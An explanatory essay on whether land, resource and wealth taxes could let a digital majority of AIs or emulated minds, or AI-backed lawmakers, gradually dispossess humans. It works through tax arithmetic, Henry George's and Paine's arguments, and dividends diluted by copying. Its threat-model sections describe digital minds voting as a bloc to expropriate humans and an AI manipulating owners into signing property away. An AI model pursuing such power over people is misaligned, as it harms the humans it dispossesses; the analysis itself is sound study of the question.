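# Land, resource and wealth taxes as a route to the gradual expropriation of biological humans

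## What humans would own, and how a tax shrinks it

A land value tax is a yearly tax on the value of a site, excluding buildings and other improvements. A wealth tax is a recurring tax on everything a person owns, minus debts. Both are ordinary taxes, but they would matter more if digital minds did nearly all the paid work. Digital minds here are software agents, either AIs or emulated human brains, that can own property, earn money and multiply by copying. Humans would then have no wages and would live off the land, natural resources and shares they owned, so a tax on those holdings would fall on their whole livelihood.

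Some people fear that a digital majority (a population of digital minds that outnumbers humans and has the deciding say in lawmaking) could tax humans out of their property by lawful steps. Others see such taxes as a fair way to share land and resources that nobody made, and still others expect digital minds to leave human property alone. No digital mind votes or sets a tax today, so all of them are arguing about a projection. Anyone can already work out the arithmetic of such taxes, though, and much of it depends on who owns what when the tax takes effect.

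### A society of retired owners

The most detailed account of such a society is *The Age of Em* (2016), by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He supposed that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it, which he called an "em", on a computer. Ems would be easy to copy, so employers could fill any number of posts with copies of a few very productive people. Competition among the copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware and power an em needs, which is too little for a human to live on. In an interview, MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that all humans would have to retire, and soon, but that collectively they would be rich and grow richer fast. The ems would crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while.

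Hanson reasoned that humans could be rich as a group because they owned everything from which the em economy grew, and could keep much of it as real estate, stocks, bonds and patents. The economist Bryan Caplan quoted that passage in a hostile review for Econlib (2016) and complained that it contradicted Hanson's description of humans as "marginalized". On Caplan's reading, humans would be outnumbered but would own most of the assets, and the ems would work for them. In another assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he called the humans "true rentiers", people who live off property and add nothing to production. Caplan doubted that humans would stay safe for long, but he and Hanson largely agree on what they would own at the outset.

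However, a person with no land or shares would have no claim on this collective fortune, and Hanson advised everyone to secure assets or insurance before the change comes. He also assumed that ems would arrive while other kinds of artificial intelligence were less than halfway to human ability, and developments in the decade since have made that order look less likely. His point about ownership doesn't depend on that assumption, because humans would own the property at the start whatever kind of machine took over the work.

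### What the law allows in 2026

Present law is far from allowing digital minds to own property or vote. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, explains that AI systems are not legal persons in the United States and have no rights or duties of their own. Four states have ruled out AI personhood by statute: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and, most recently, Tennessee. The Tennessee act, which the legislative tracker FastDemocracy dates to 28 April 2026, excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state code. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AI systems from owning property, among other things.

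Delaware officials, by contrast, want to create a new kind of company managed by an AI agent. According to the Fortune (2026) article that announced the plan, the company could, at the agent's direction, hold and dispose of property and go to court in its own name. The draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), requires a single "member" who supplies the capital and has the right to the profits. That member must be a living human or an ordinary Delaware company, partnership or trust, and one AI company may not be the member of another. The agent would therefore control property without owning it, and the profits would go to the member.

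The scheme is not yet law either. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the law firm, reports that the bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027 and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless lawmakers extended it. Argentina's government has also proposed "non-human corporations", but CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* found that each would need a human administrator to oversee it.

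Voting is further off still. The closest AI has come to electoral politics is a handful of stunts. Tennessee House Republicans, in *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), cited candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for office. The commentary in AI Frontiers takes seriously the worry that, if each copy of an AI had a vote, a single company could create large numbers of voters by copying software. Hanson judged that one vote per em would work badly, but that weighting votes by an em's running speed might be feasible with intrusive monitoring. Humans would have a small minority of the votes under either rule.

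### The tax base and the people who bear it

A tax has a base, which is what is taxed, and a rate, which is the fraction of the base that the government takes. The main base today is labour. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) write in *The future of tax policy* that about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, and they expect that base to shrink as AI reduces the demand for human workers. They also describe a later stage, which they call hypothetical, in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, so the companies show little taxable profit. The government would then need a different tax base.

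Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first. They also recommend taxing rents, meaning returns above what it takes to induce an activity, such as the returns on unimproved land. The owner did not create the land and cannot remove it to avoid the tax, so the tax discourages no investment. If autonomous AI systems come to drive the economy, Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments consider taxing the resources those systems accumulate. Human property is therefore one of several things a government might tax, though it is an attractive one because land cannot be moved out of the country.

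Economists say the *incidence* of a tax is on whoever ends up poorer because of it, who is often not the person who sends in the money. If a landlord pays a tax and raises the rent to cover it, the incidence is on the tenant. In the textbook case, a landlord can't pass on a tax on bare land this way. The number of sites stays the same, tenants will pay only what they would have paid before, and any landlord who could have charged more would already have been doing so. The loss therefore falls on whoever owns the land when the tax becomes known.

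### One household, one plot

A family without wages might own a plot of land and 500,000 in shares. The plot's ground rent, which is what the site would earn if it had no buildings, is 25,000 a year. The shares yield 5 per cent, which is also 25,000 a year. Because the family lives on the plot, it avoids paying ground rent to someone else but receives no cash from the land. All its cash income comes from the shares.

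What is the plot worth? A buyer who can earn 5 per cent elsewhere (the discount rate) will pay the price at which 25,000 a year is a 5 per cent return, which is 500,000. Now the government announces a permanent tax of 5 per cent a year on the value of land. The buyer subtracts the tax before deciding what to offer, and needs

rent − (tax rate × price) = discount rate × price,

which rearranges to

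price = rent / (discount rate + tax rate).

With these numbers the price is 25,000 / 0.10, or 250,000, so the plot has lost half its value before anyone has paid the tax. Buyers subtract the future taxes from what they offer, and the resulting fall in price is called *capitalisation*.

| Yearly tax on land value | Price of the plot | Yearly tax bill | Share of ground rent taken |
|---|---|---|---|
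| none | 500,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 416,667 | 4,167 | 17% |
| 5% | 250,000 | 12,500 | 50% |
| 10% | 166,667 | 16,667 | 67% |
| 45% | 50,000 | 22,500 | 90% |

The family cannot avoid the loss by selling. If it stays, it pays the 12,500 tax out of its 25,000 of share dividends and has 12,500 a year left to live on. If it sells the site for 250,000 and buys more shares, its dividends rise to 37,500, but it must then rent a comparable site for 25,000, which again leaves 12,500. The buyer loses nothing. He pays 250,000 for a site worth 25,000 a year, and after the 12,500 tax his net benefit is 12,500, the same 5 per cent he could have earned elsewhere. He pays the tax each year but is no worse off for it, because the family already bore it through the lower sale price.

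A law could apply the same tax to every landowner and still place nearly the whole loss on humans, if humans own the land when the tax is announced and digital minds buy it afterwards. Later buyers are protected only against the taxes they foresaw. If the rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent without warning, the price of the plot falls again, from 250,000 to about 167,000, and whoever owns it that day bears the loss.

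Postponing the tax only partly prevents an immediate fall in the plot's value. If lawmakers announce today that the 5 per cent tax will begin in 20 years, the plot still loses about 94,000 at once, which is the later loss of 250,000 discounted over 20 years. Even a rumour can lower the price, since buyers who put the chance of an immediate tax at one in ten, and who are indifferent to risk, will offer 25,000 less.

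The formula simplifies by assuming a constant rent, a constant discount rate and a tax that everyone expects to last. If buyers expect the rent to grow, the growth rate is subtracted from the denominator. With growth of 3 per cent a year, the untaxed plot is worth 1,250,000 and the taxed one about 357,000, a loss of 71 per cent instead of 50 per cent. A higher discount rate reduces the percentage loss. At 10 per cent, with no growth, the same tax removes only a third of the price. An AI boom might raise both the growth rate and the discount rate, and it is hard to know which effect would be larger. The formula also leaves out what the government does with the revenue. If it paid the revenue out in equal shares as a dividend, 12,500 a year would fully offset the example family's loss.

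### The slow arithmetic of a wealth tax

A wealth tax may not lower the price of the shares the way a land value tax lowers the price of land. Any buyer of a site would owe the land value tax and so offers less for it, whereas a wealth tax depends on who owns the shares. If enough buyers are exempt, because they live abroad or because the tax does not cover digital minds, the share price need not fall at all, and taxed owners instead lose wealth each year as they pay the tax.

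If the family's shares, but not its plot, were taxed at 2 per cent a year, after one year the holding would be worth 98 per cent of what it would have been without the tax. After two years it would be worth 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 per cent, and after 50 years 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the figure after 50 years would be about 61 per cent, and at 5 per cent a year about 8 per cent. These percentages are the same however well the shares do, so long as the tax does not change the return or the proportion of its holding that the family spends.

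Whether the family gets poorer in absolute terms depends on how much it spends. If it spent nothing and reinvested all its returns, its 500,000 would grow to about 5.7 million in 50 years without the tax and about 2.1 million with it. The taxed sum is 36 per cent of the untaxed one, but still about four times what the family began with. A family without wages, however, has to live on its returns. If it spends the full 5 per cent yield and sells shares to pay the tax, after 50 years it has about 182,000 left and its annual income has fallen from 25,000 to about 9,100. To keep the 500,000 intact, it must pay the 10,000 tax out of its 25,000 yield and live on the rest, so the 2 per cent tax on its wealth takes 40 per cent of its income.

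### Three losses, and the word "expropriation"

Talk of humans losing their wealth to digital minds can refer to quite different things, which the numbers above help to distinguish.

Humans can end up with a smaller share of a growing economy without any tax. Hanson expected the human fraction of wealth to fall while total human wealth rose fast, because the em economy would double every few weeks and much of the new wealth would belong to others. A family in that position can buy more than its grandparents could, and its holdings have not shrunk, but it has less influence and may be outbid for anything in fixed supply.

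A fall in the absolute value of a family's holdings is harsher, because the family can buy less than before. This happens when its plot drops in value from 500,000 to 250,000, or its shares dwindle to 182,000.

Whether a family loses its particular home depends more on cash than on wealth. After the 5 per cent land value tax, the example family is worth 750,000 and can pay its bill because it owns shares. Another family might have the same 750,000 entirely in the larger plot where it lives, with a bill of 37,500 a year and no income. It has to borrow, sell or fall into arrears, which can end in tax forfeiture, the loss of property to the state or a buyer because the tax on it went unpaid. A family can also lose the house it has lived in for fifty years but end up richer, if the site has risen enough in value, so an economist might record no loss even though the family would probably feel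 one.

People disagree about which of these taxes count as *expropriation*, and calculation can't resolve the disagreement. Some people judge by the rate. A 1 per cent tax takes a sixth of the value of the example plot, which few would call a seizure, while a 45 per cent tax leaves the family with the title deed and a tenth of the value. The table doesn't show the rate at which a tax becomes expropriation. Other people judge by the target, and object to even a modest tax if it singles out a group, or if it is neutrally worded but applies only to things that one group alone owns. Others judge by the purpose, and distinguish a tax that pays for drains from an identical one that lawmakers have set to clear the occupants off the land. Still others would accept almost any rate that a household can pay from its income, but would object to a forced sale.

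Some people reject all of them because they think the rent of land never rightfully belonged to the owner, so a tax on it takes nothing from him. Courts have their own tests for whether a tax is confiscatory, meaning that it leaves the owner too little. A person could consistently hold that the 5 per cent tax on the example plot is a fair tax and that auctioning the plot for arrears is an expropriation.

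## The case that lawful taxes could dispossess humans

People who fear lawful dispossession often start from the space humans occupy. The site under a family's flat might hold several hundred server racks instead. If digital minds ran the economy and taxed land at its value in that use, as followers of the nineteenth-century economist Henry George would, a family without wages might be unable to pay. Digital minds might also tax matter itself, so that a person owed money on the carbon in his body. They could lawfully set the rate so high that humans died out.

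The fear is that humans would own land, energy and minerals the digital economy could use, while producing little or nothing it needed. Digital minds would hold the real power, and in time the law would shift to suit them. They could take human property without soldiers, because a tax office and a court can remove an owner who doesn't pay. Legislatures raise taxes all the time, so no single vote would look like an expropriation.

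Suppose demand for server space raises the ground rent of the example family's plot tenfold, from 25,000 to 250,000 a year, and the government taxes land value at 5 per cent. The plot is now worth 2.5 million and the tax is 125,000 a year, five times the family's income from shares. The family could have stayed if there were no tax, but now it will probably have to sell. Putting the 2.5 million from the sale into shares would raise its income to 150,000 a year, so it would not be poor. But renting a similar site would cost 250,000 a year, so the family would have to move somewhere cheaper. People who warn of human extinction assume that no cheaper land would be left.

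It is less clear that humans would produce nothing of use. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, modelled an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, rather than falling to zero, and humans may keep some work that growth does not depend on. But labour's share of national income does go to zero, because computing power keeps expanding and drives the growth of output. People could therefore keep earning wages while contributing only a tiny share of output and government revenue. That may be enough to support the fear about taxes, since a government can neglect people whose work it hardly depends on without losing much.

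### Property depends on power

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit (2026) argued that economists who write about the world after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do practically all the cognitive work humans do) tend to change a few parameters and assume that the structure of society stays as it is. He complained that they rely too easily on protections such as legal title, which is the obvious objection to the claim that lawful taxes could dispossess humans.

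Property was one of Kulveit's examples. Most economic models assume well-defined and enforced property rights, but he pointed out that in practice a property right is often a row in a database run by the state or a company. The row protects the owner only while the state has the force to back it, can detect violations and is willing to act as an independent enforcer. Communist, colonial and despotic governments have shown that private property depends on power even when everyone involved is human. He criticised work by well-known economists, including Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*.

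The same criticism applies to Korinek and Lockwood's tax advice, which is useful if humans still set the taxes. A digital majority could use Korinek and Lockwood's case for taxing land to justify taxing human landowners.

Kulveit is right that anyone who assumes property rights will stay stable is also assuming something about who governs. But this doesn't show that human property rights would fail, because the prediction that digital minds would strip humans of their property also rests on assumptions about government that its supporters have to defend.

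### A state that no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a state that has answered to its citizens for generations could stop doing so, without a coup or a coordinated plot by AIs, once it no longer needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper argues that this need pushed governments to become more inclusive. States had a reason to build schools when they wanted skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they wanted motivated armies. Even collecting taxes depends on most people paying without being forced. Citizens visibly steer the state through elections, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the state's dependence on its citizens may matter more.

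AI could end the state's dependence on its citizens. A state that lived mainly on taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented. AI might also give it more influence over culture and behaviour than any state has had, and people would find it harder to organise in response. Governments have seized property and revoked rights before, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, but those governments still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI did the work instead, a government might survive without meeting those needs.

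Companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence policy, and the policy would help them grow wealthier. A legislature made up entirely of humans could pass the taxes on these companies' behalf, so humans could be dispossessed without digital minds voting or owning anything.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe an economy in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though society as a whole is rich. This could happen if AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. Rising bids for land would mostly hurt tenants, because a family that owns its plot can refuse to sell. A land value tax weakens that protection, because the family's tax bill rises as others bid more for the land.

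This argument assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people nearly everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios, one of them *Gradual Disempowerment*, and observes that accounts of this type assume uninterrupted technological progress alongside a gradual loss of human power. If progress stalled while humans still did some essential jobs, the state would still need the people who did them.

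The nearest existing comparison is the *rentier state*, which earns most of its income from oil or another resource instead of from its citizens' work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make this comparison in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. They write that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, and that a core reason is that the state has no incentive to look after them. They want governments to tax the use of AI models early, before they lose the incentive to do so.

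The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are far from destitute. The Gulf monarchies have spent a good deal of oil money on public jobs and subsidies while giving citizens little say in government. These countries are better evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would lose their livelihoods.

The Gulf oil states also expose a weakness in the argument about taxes. States with plenty of oil money tend to tax their citizens lightly because they don't need the revenue. Saudi Arabia, for example, levies no income tax on its citizens' salaries. A state that lived on AI profits would likewise have little need for revenue from human households, so it would need another motive to tax them. The most plausible is that someone with influence wanted the land or the energy for another use. The comparison is imperfect, because Gulf rulers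 still depend on human soldiers and police and have reason to fear a revolt, and AI might remove those restraints.

### Why a tax would work quietly

*On Owning Galaxies* suggests a lawful route other than taxation, in which an advanced AI could respect property rights in name and still find a way to get people to sign everything away in a legally binding form. Each owner would have to sign, however, and a wary one could refuse, whereas a tax doesn't require the owner's consent. Taxation also relies on institutions that people already accept, such as land registries, assessors and courts. If a family falls into arrears, the state can take its land by tax forfeiture under rules that humans wrote.

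Later increases in a land value tax are also easier to pass than the first, because each rise lowers the price of the land on which the next is charged. Suppose the example plot's ground rent is back at 25,000, the discount rate is 5 per cent, and a legislature raises the tax one percentage point at a time. Buyers don't foresee any of the rises, but they expect each new rate to last. The first point costs the family 4,167 a year and cuts the price of the plot by 17 per cent. The tenth adds only about 600 a year to the bill and cuts the remaining price by about 7 per cent. By then the tax absorbs two thirds of the ground rent, although no later increase has cost the family as much as the first.

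Lawmakers could give a respectable reason for each tax increase, which would make it hard to tell at the time whether fears of expropriation were justified. Governments regularly raise property taxes without dispossessing the owners, so a series of increases would be weak evidence that dispossession had begun.

### Taxing humans and sparing one another

Some people expect digital minds to coordinate to take human property while continuing to respect their own. *The case for AI property rights*, among other sources, argues that AIs who expropriated humans would each have to fear being next. Those who expect selective expropriation answer that majorities have often taken the property of a wealthy group with little political power and kept their own secure.

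Taxes could be used to dispossess humans because lawmakers can choose what to tax. Digital minds don't need homes, so a heavy tax on residential land would cost them little unless they owned some. They would find it harder to agree on a tax on all land, because a digital mind that had just bought a plot would lose as much from an unexpected increase as a human owner would, and would have the same reason to vote against it.

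If AI systems can own capital and invest it better than humans can, the human share of wealth will shrink without any expropriation, and taking what remains will hardly be worth a political fight. Land may be an exception, because a well-placed site is just as useful for servers whether humans own half of the world's wealth or a thousandth.

The argument for selective expropriation mostly assumes that digital minds would vote as a bloc. They might be as divided as humans, with some owning land, some working for human clients and some competing with each other. But thousands of copies of one mind would begin with the same opinions, and might agree more readily than thousands of people.

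People who hold this view argue for their other large assumption, that digital minds would be indifferent to humans, by comparing humans with today's pensioners, who own a good deal and no longer work. Younger people could vote to take pensioners' savings, but they hold back because they expect to retire themselves, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organise against older people who already have wealth and influence. Digital minds would never become biological humans and would have no human parents. Only the difficulty of organising would restrain them, and it might not do so for long if they were much cleverer than humans.

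The pensioner comparison fits some digital minds better than others. Hanson's ems would remember human childhoods and might have living human mothers, so indifference would be surprising, at least in the early copies. An AI system built from scratch might care about humans if its developers had trained it to, and researchers disagree about how reliably they can do that. The comparison explains what indifferent minds might do but gives little reason to think trained AIs would be indifferent.

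A calculation in Kulveit's essay counts against this fear as well as against the economists. If a conclusion depends on ten assumptions and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, all ten are right in only 0.6 per cent of cases. A digital majority could tax humans out of their property only if digital minds gained political power, voted together on taxes and did not care what happened to humans, and if no constitution stopped them. At 60 per cent each, the chance of all four is about 13 per cent. The 60 per cent is only an illustration, and multiplying the chances treats the four conditions as independent. They probably aren't, because minds that cared nothing for humans would find it easier to unite against them, which would make the combined chance higher. Human lawmakers acting for AI companies could also pass such taxes before any digital mind had a vote.

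## The case that land and resources should be taxed and the proceeds shared

In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), Henry George denied that the rent of land belongs to the landowner. If he was right, a land tax does not dispossess the owner. He wanted the government to tax away the rent and abolish every other tax. According to Econlib's *Henry George*, he borrowed much of the idea from the economists David Ricardo, James Mill and John Stuart Mill. But he won it a popular following in the United States, and he nearly became mayor of New York.

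### What a person can own

George began from the claim that people own themselves and therefore own what they make. In a chapter called *The Injustice of Private Property in Land*, he traced the ownership of his pen back through a stationer and an importer to the people who dug up the material and shaped it. Land has no such maker. George traced Californian titles back through Mexico and the Spanish king to a pope who had divided up lands nobody had yet discovered. He added that an owner whose title rests on force can't complain when force annuls it. Humans who expect to be outnumbered have reason to worry about that principle, since it could be applied to their own land.

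George concluded that everyone has an equal right to use land. He used rent to measure what each holder owed, rather than proposing to divide the land into equal plots. A plot that is no better than land anyone can have for free commands no rent. When people compete for a better plot, its rent measures the holder's advantage over everyone else. George would let the holder stay undisturbed if he paid that amount to the community.

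George also thought the community had created the rent. In *The Proposition Tried by the Canons of Taxation*, he pointed out that land values rise as a population grows, and that if the largest community scattered, its land would be worth nothing. He would leave houses untaxed because their value comes from the people who built them. Suppose again that demand for server space raises the ground rent of the example family's plot from 25,000 to 250,000 a year. The family did nothing to produce the extra 225,000, so by George's reasoning it belongs to the community that did, which might be mostly digital.

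George's argument about production is essentially the one Korinek and Lockwood make today. He wrote that Egyptian peasants cut down their date trees when Muhammad Ali taxed the trees, but that a tax twice as large on the land had no such effect. He argued that a land tax does not discourage production unless it exceeds the rent. He expected output to rise, because an owner taxed the full rent of an idle site could no longer afford to keep it idle. He was thinking of speculators, but a digital majority might also regard a family garden as idle land.

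George wrote that "it is not necessary to confiscate land; it is only necessary to confiscate rent." Owners could keep their title deeds and still sell or bequeath their land. He preferred a tax to open nationalisation partly because it would be less of a shock, and remarked that successful founders of tyranny had also known how to make great changes under old forms. People fear something very similar from a digital majority. George would have replied that a quiet method is acceptable if the claim behind it is just.

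George's principles would also rule out some of the taxes people fear. They don't support a wealth tax on the family's shares, except where the companies' value comes from land or minerals. He thought it unjust even to tax patents, because they reward the inventor's labour. A tax on the carbon in a person's body would contradict his starting point that people own themselves.

### Paine's compensation for a lost inheritance

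Thomas Paine had made a related case more than 80 years earlier in *Agrarian Justice*, which he wrote in the winter of 1795–96. He argued that the uncultivated earth was the common property of the human race. Cultivation had increased the value of land tenfold, but the private ownership it brought in had taken the natural inheritance of more than half the people in every nation. Landowners therefore owed the community a ground rent.

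Paine wanted a national fund that would pay everyone 15 pounds at the age of 21 and 10 pounds a year from the age of 50. The rich would be paid too, because the money was "a right, and not a charity". He didn't blame the present owners, and would have taxed their property only when it passed to heirs. He estimated that about 43 million pounds of property in England was inherited each year, and that a tenth of it was natural inheritance. The fund would collect that tenth, plus another tenth of property that went to distant relatives or strangers, for a total of about 5.7 million pounds a year.

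He justified this by the principle that nobody born after civilisation began should be worse off than if they had been born before it. If the same principle applied to the arrival of digital minds, it would entitle every human to at least the living they would have had if digital minds had never arrived. For people without wages, this is a firmer guarantee than an equal share of the rent, which could be very small.

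### Latecomers with a claim

George argued that occupying land first doesn't give anyone the right to keep it forever. He compared the first occupant to a banquet guest who turns back all the chairs and makes the others bargain for their food, and to a railway passenger who covers every seat with his luggage. He thought a settler could use as much land as he liked until other people needed it. He also argued that even if everyone alive agreed to give up their equal rights to land, they could not give up the rights of those born later.

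George was writing about humans, and he based their equality on the will of a Creator. But someone who accepts his reasoning would find it hard to deny a claim to land to digital minds that have moral standing, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. Such minds would be latecomers, like every human child. If digital minds lack moral standing, George's rule would treat them as products of labour, owned by their makers. Their claim to land therefore depends on whether they have moral standing, which the theory of rent cannot settle.

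Some philosophers think digital minds could have a stronger claim to resources than humans do. In *Sharing the world with digital minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) considered minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence", and suggested that mass-produced digital minds might collectively benefit vastly from relatively small amounts of resources. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that their term "super-beneficiaries" means beings that are much better than humans at turning resources into wellbeing.

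A utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, would have a reason to give such minds more than an equal share. George would not, because the equal right to land he argued for doesn't depend on how much anyone enjoys it. The utilitarian argument is probably the greater worry for humans, since it has no natural limit short of giving digital minds nearly everything. A utilitarian might still stop short of this in case utilitarianism is wrong, or because humans would resist. Many other moral views don't rank claims by the amount of wellbeing at stake.

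A companion post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds' claims could outweigh human claims. One digital mind might benefit more from a resource than one human does, or digital minds might be so numerous that together they outweigh humans. If tax proceeds are shared, a stronger individual claim might justify a larger payment to each digital mind, but greater numbers justify only more payments, and someone has to decide how many copies to make.

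### Land as the input nobody can multiply

Economists can support a similar policy without deciding who deserves the land. If AI makes it cheap to add labour and machinery, more users will compete for land and bid up its rent. Landowners would then collect part of the gains from AI without having helped to produce them.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys the proposals for sharing those gains. It cites Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2019) among the economists who favour taxing land. Land can't be moved, its supply is more or less fixed, and data centres and factories need it. A tax on energy has some of the same attractions, and meters already record how much electricity each user takes.

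*Secular Trends in Wealth and Heterogeneous Capital: Land is Back... and Should Be Taxed* (Bonnet, Flamerie de La Chapelle and colleagues, 2019) argues for a land tax as part of a wider debate about wealth. Its subtitle plays on "Capital is Back", Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman's paper on the ratio of wealth to income in rich countries. Unlike a tax on machines, a tax on land can't discourage investment, so a government that wants to redistribute wealth could tax land and tax other capital less.

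The amount of money there would be to share is less certain. Philip Trammell and co-author Patel, whom Growiec and colleagues cite, point out that natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income, a share that has been fairly flat and may take a long time to rise much. If the government took the whole 5 per cent and paid it out equally, each person would receive a twentieth of the average income, which would be a modest pension in a rich society but far too little to live on in a poor one.

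Growiec and colleagues expect the scarce input to be physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, whose share of income would approach 100 per cent once AI could do all essential work. They think taxing capital, or giving everyone a stake in it, would reduce inequality more reliably than taxing land or energy. But their formal model leaves out land and energy, so it can't show which input would be scarcest. The answer matters for George's case because people make robots and chips, so a tax on them would take what someone produced and might discourage people from building more factories.

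### Owners who paid for their land

The family in the example may have bought its plot for 500,000, saved from wages the government had already taxed. It never seized land from anyone. The seller has the money, but a new tax would fall on the family. This is the most natural objection to George, and he answered it harshly.

In *Claim of Land Owners to Compensation*, George opposed paying landowners any compensation. He said that private rent was a fresh robbery every day, so stopping it was only just. He also pointed out that a court gives nothing to an innocent buyer whose land turns out to belong to someone else. The comparison is weak because that buyer's title was faulty under existing law, whereas the family's title was good and the state that now wants the rent had registered the sale.

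George's arithmetic is a better argument against compensation than his analogy. A 5 per cent land value tax takes 250,000 off the price of the family's plot, and the government would have to borrow that sum to compensate them. At 5 per cent, the interest would be 12,500 a year, which would use up everything the tax collects and leave nothing to share.

Buying the land outright could be worse. If rent is expected to grow by 3 per cent a year, the untaxed plot's price is 1,250,000. The interest on that would be 62,500 a year, while the current rent is only 25,000. George complained that the public would be paying owners for increases that hadn't happened yet.

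John Stuart Mill had proposed a milder plan, in which the state would value all land at the start and take only later increases in value. If land values rose by 4 per cent a year, those increases would make up about 69 per cent of the total value after 30 years, so the public would eventually get most of it. George thought the plan might be better than nothing but would permanently preserve landowners' existing advantage.

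Mill's plan would protect the family's original wealth but perhaps not its home. If the ground rent rose from 25,000 to 250,000 a year and the state taxed away the whole increase each year, the family would owe 225,000 out of an income of 25,000. It would have to sell and leave, though a buyer would still pay 500,000 because the land would yield 25,000 a year after the tax.

George insisted that ordinary homeowners would gain from his tax. In *Of the Effect Upon Individuals and Classes*, he compared a homeowner to a man who buys boots just before the price falls. The boots are as useful as ever, and the next pair will be cheaper. Unlike the boots, though, the home would come with a yearly tax bill, which George expected the homeowner to pay out of higher wages and the savings from abolishing other taxes. The example family has no wages. A tax on its full ground rent would take 25,000 a year,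 all the cash it has, so it would need a dividend or very large savings on other taxes.

### Separating the site from the work done on it

A land tax is supposed to spare whatever the owner has added, but assessors can't always tell what that is. A buyer pays a single price for a field and its drains. Paine thought private landownership began because nobody could separate the cultivation from the ground. According to Growiec and colleagues, Trammell and Patel raise the same difficulty about land and the infrastructure on it.

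In *The Injustice of Private Property in Land*, George argues that improvements eventually blend into the land, and that the individual's right to them then gives way to the common right. This makes the tax easier to collect, but it contradicts his claim that people own what they make. An owner who expected to lose his drains might never dig them. Minerals raise a similar problem, since nobody made the ore but somebody had to pay to find it.

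George suggested a more practical remedy, which was to leave owners a percentage of the rent. Suppose the assessor mistakes 5,000 worth of improvements for land and values the family's ground rent at 30,000 instead of 25,000. A tax on all of it would take 5,000 too much each year, whereas a tax of 80 per cent would take 24,000, which is still less than the true rent. At that rate, the assessor could overvalue the rent by a quarter before the tax began to take any of the income from the owner's improvements.

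### Sharing with copies

Under George's plan, every member of the community would benefit from the rent. The simplest way to arrange this is a dividend. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) gives Alaska's fund as a working example of a government that owns capital and distributes the returns. Equal shares would make a land tax much easier for humans to accept, as long as the number of claimants did not grow.

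Suppose the tax raises 10 trillion a year and the proceeds are shared equally among 10 billion humans, so each receives 1,000. Then 990 billion digital minds gain an equal claim, which brings the number of recipients to a trillion.

| Yearly pool | Who may claim | Dividend per head | Share going to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 10 billion humans | 1,000 | 100% |
| 10 trillion | humans and 990 billion digital minds | 10 | 1% |
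| 100 trillion | humans and 990 billion digital minds | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 trillion | humans and 990 billion digital minds | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 trillion | 10 billion humans only | 100,000 | 100% |

Humans get their 1,000 back only if the pool grows a hundredfold. George held that land values rise with population, which gives some reason to expect growth, but humans need the pool to grow at least as fast as the number of claimants. At 3 per cent a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 156 years. In an economy that doubled every month, roughly as Hanson imagined, it could take seven months, but software might be copied even faster.

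Even a hundredfold increase would not make humans as well off as before in every respect. If the pool grew because land rents rose a hundredfold, the 1,000 would rent only a hundredth of the land it did before. It might still buy as much food or medicine, if their prices had not risen with rents. Humans could live comfortably on their dividend but be unable to afford the places where they used to live.

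Equal shares would also reward copying. If a digital mind costs 200 a year to run and receives a dividend of 1,000, whoever can collect that dividend has a reason to make another copy. With a pool of 10 trillion, copying would continue until there were 50 billion claimants and the dividend had fallen to 200. That would still cover a digital mind's running costs, but probably not a human's living costs. Human families also create new claimants, but they take much longer and spend far more on each.

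A dividend reserved for humans would avoid the dilution, but digital minds would have reason to complain, since they might do most of the work that made the land valuable and receive none of the rent. George's followers would have to concede that latecomers were being shut out, and utilitarians would object that the money could do more good elsewhere. An em might especially resent the rule, since it would remember receiving the dividend as a human.

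The government could instead give one dividend to each original mind and make its copies share it. Nobody would then profit from copying, and humans would keep a larger part of the pool. However, a copy that had lived its own life for years could fairly say it was a separate person. George's reasoning would then entitle it to a full share, just as it would entitle each child to a full share rather than a portion of their father's.

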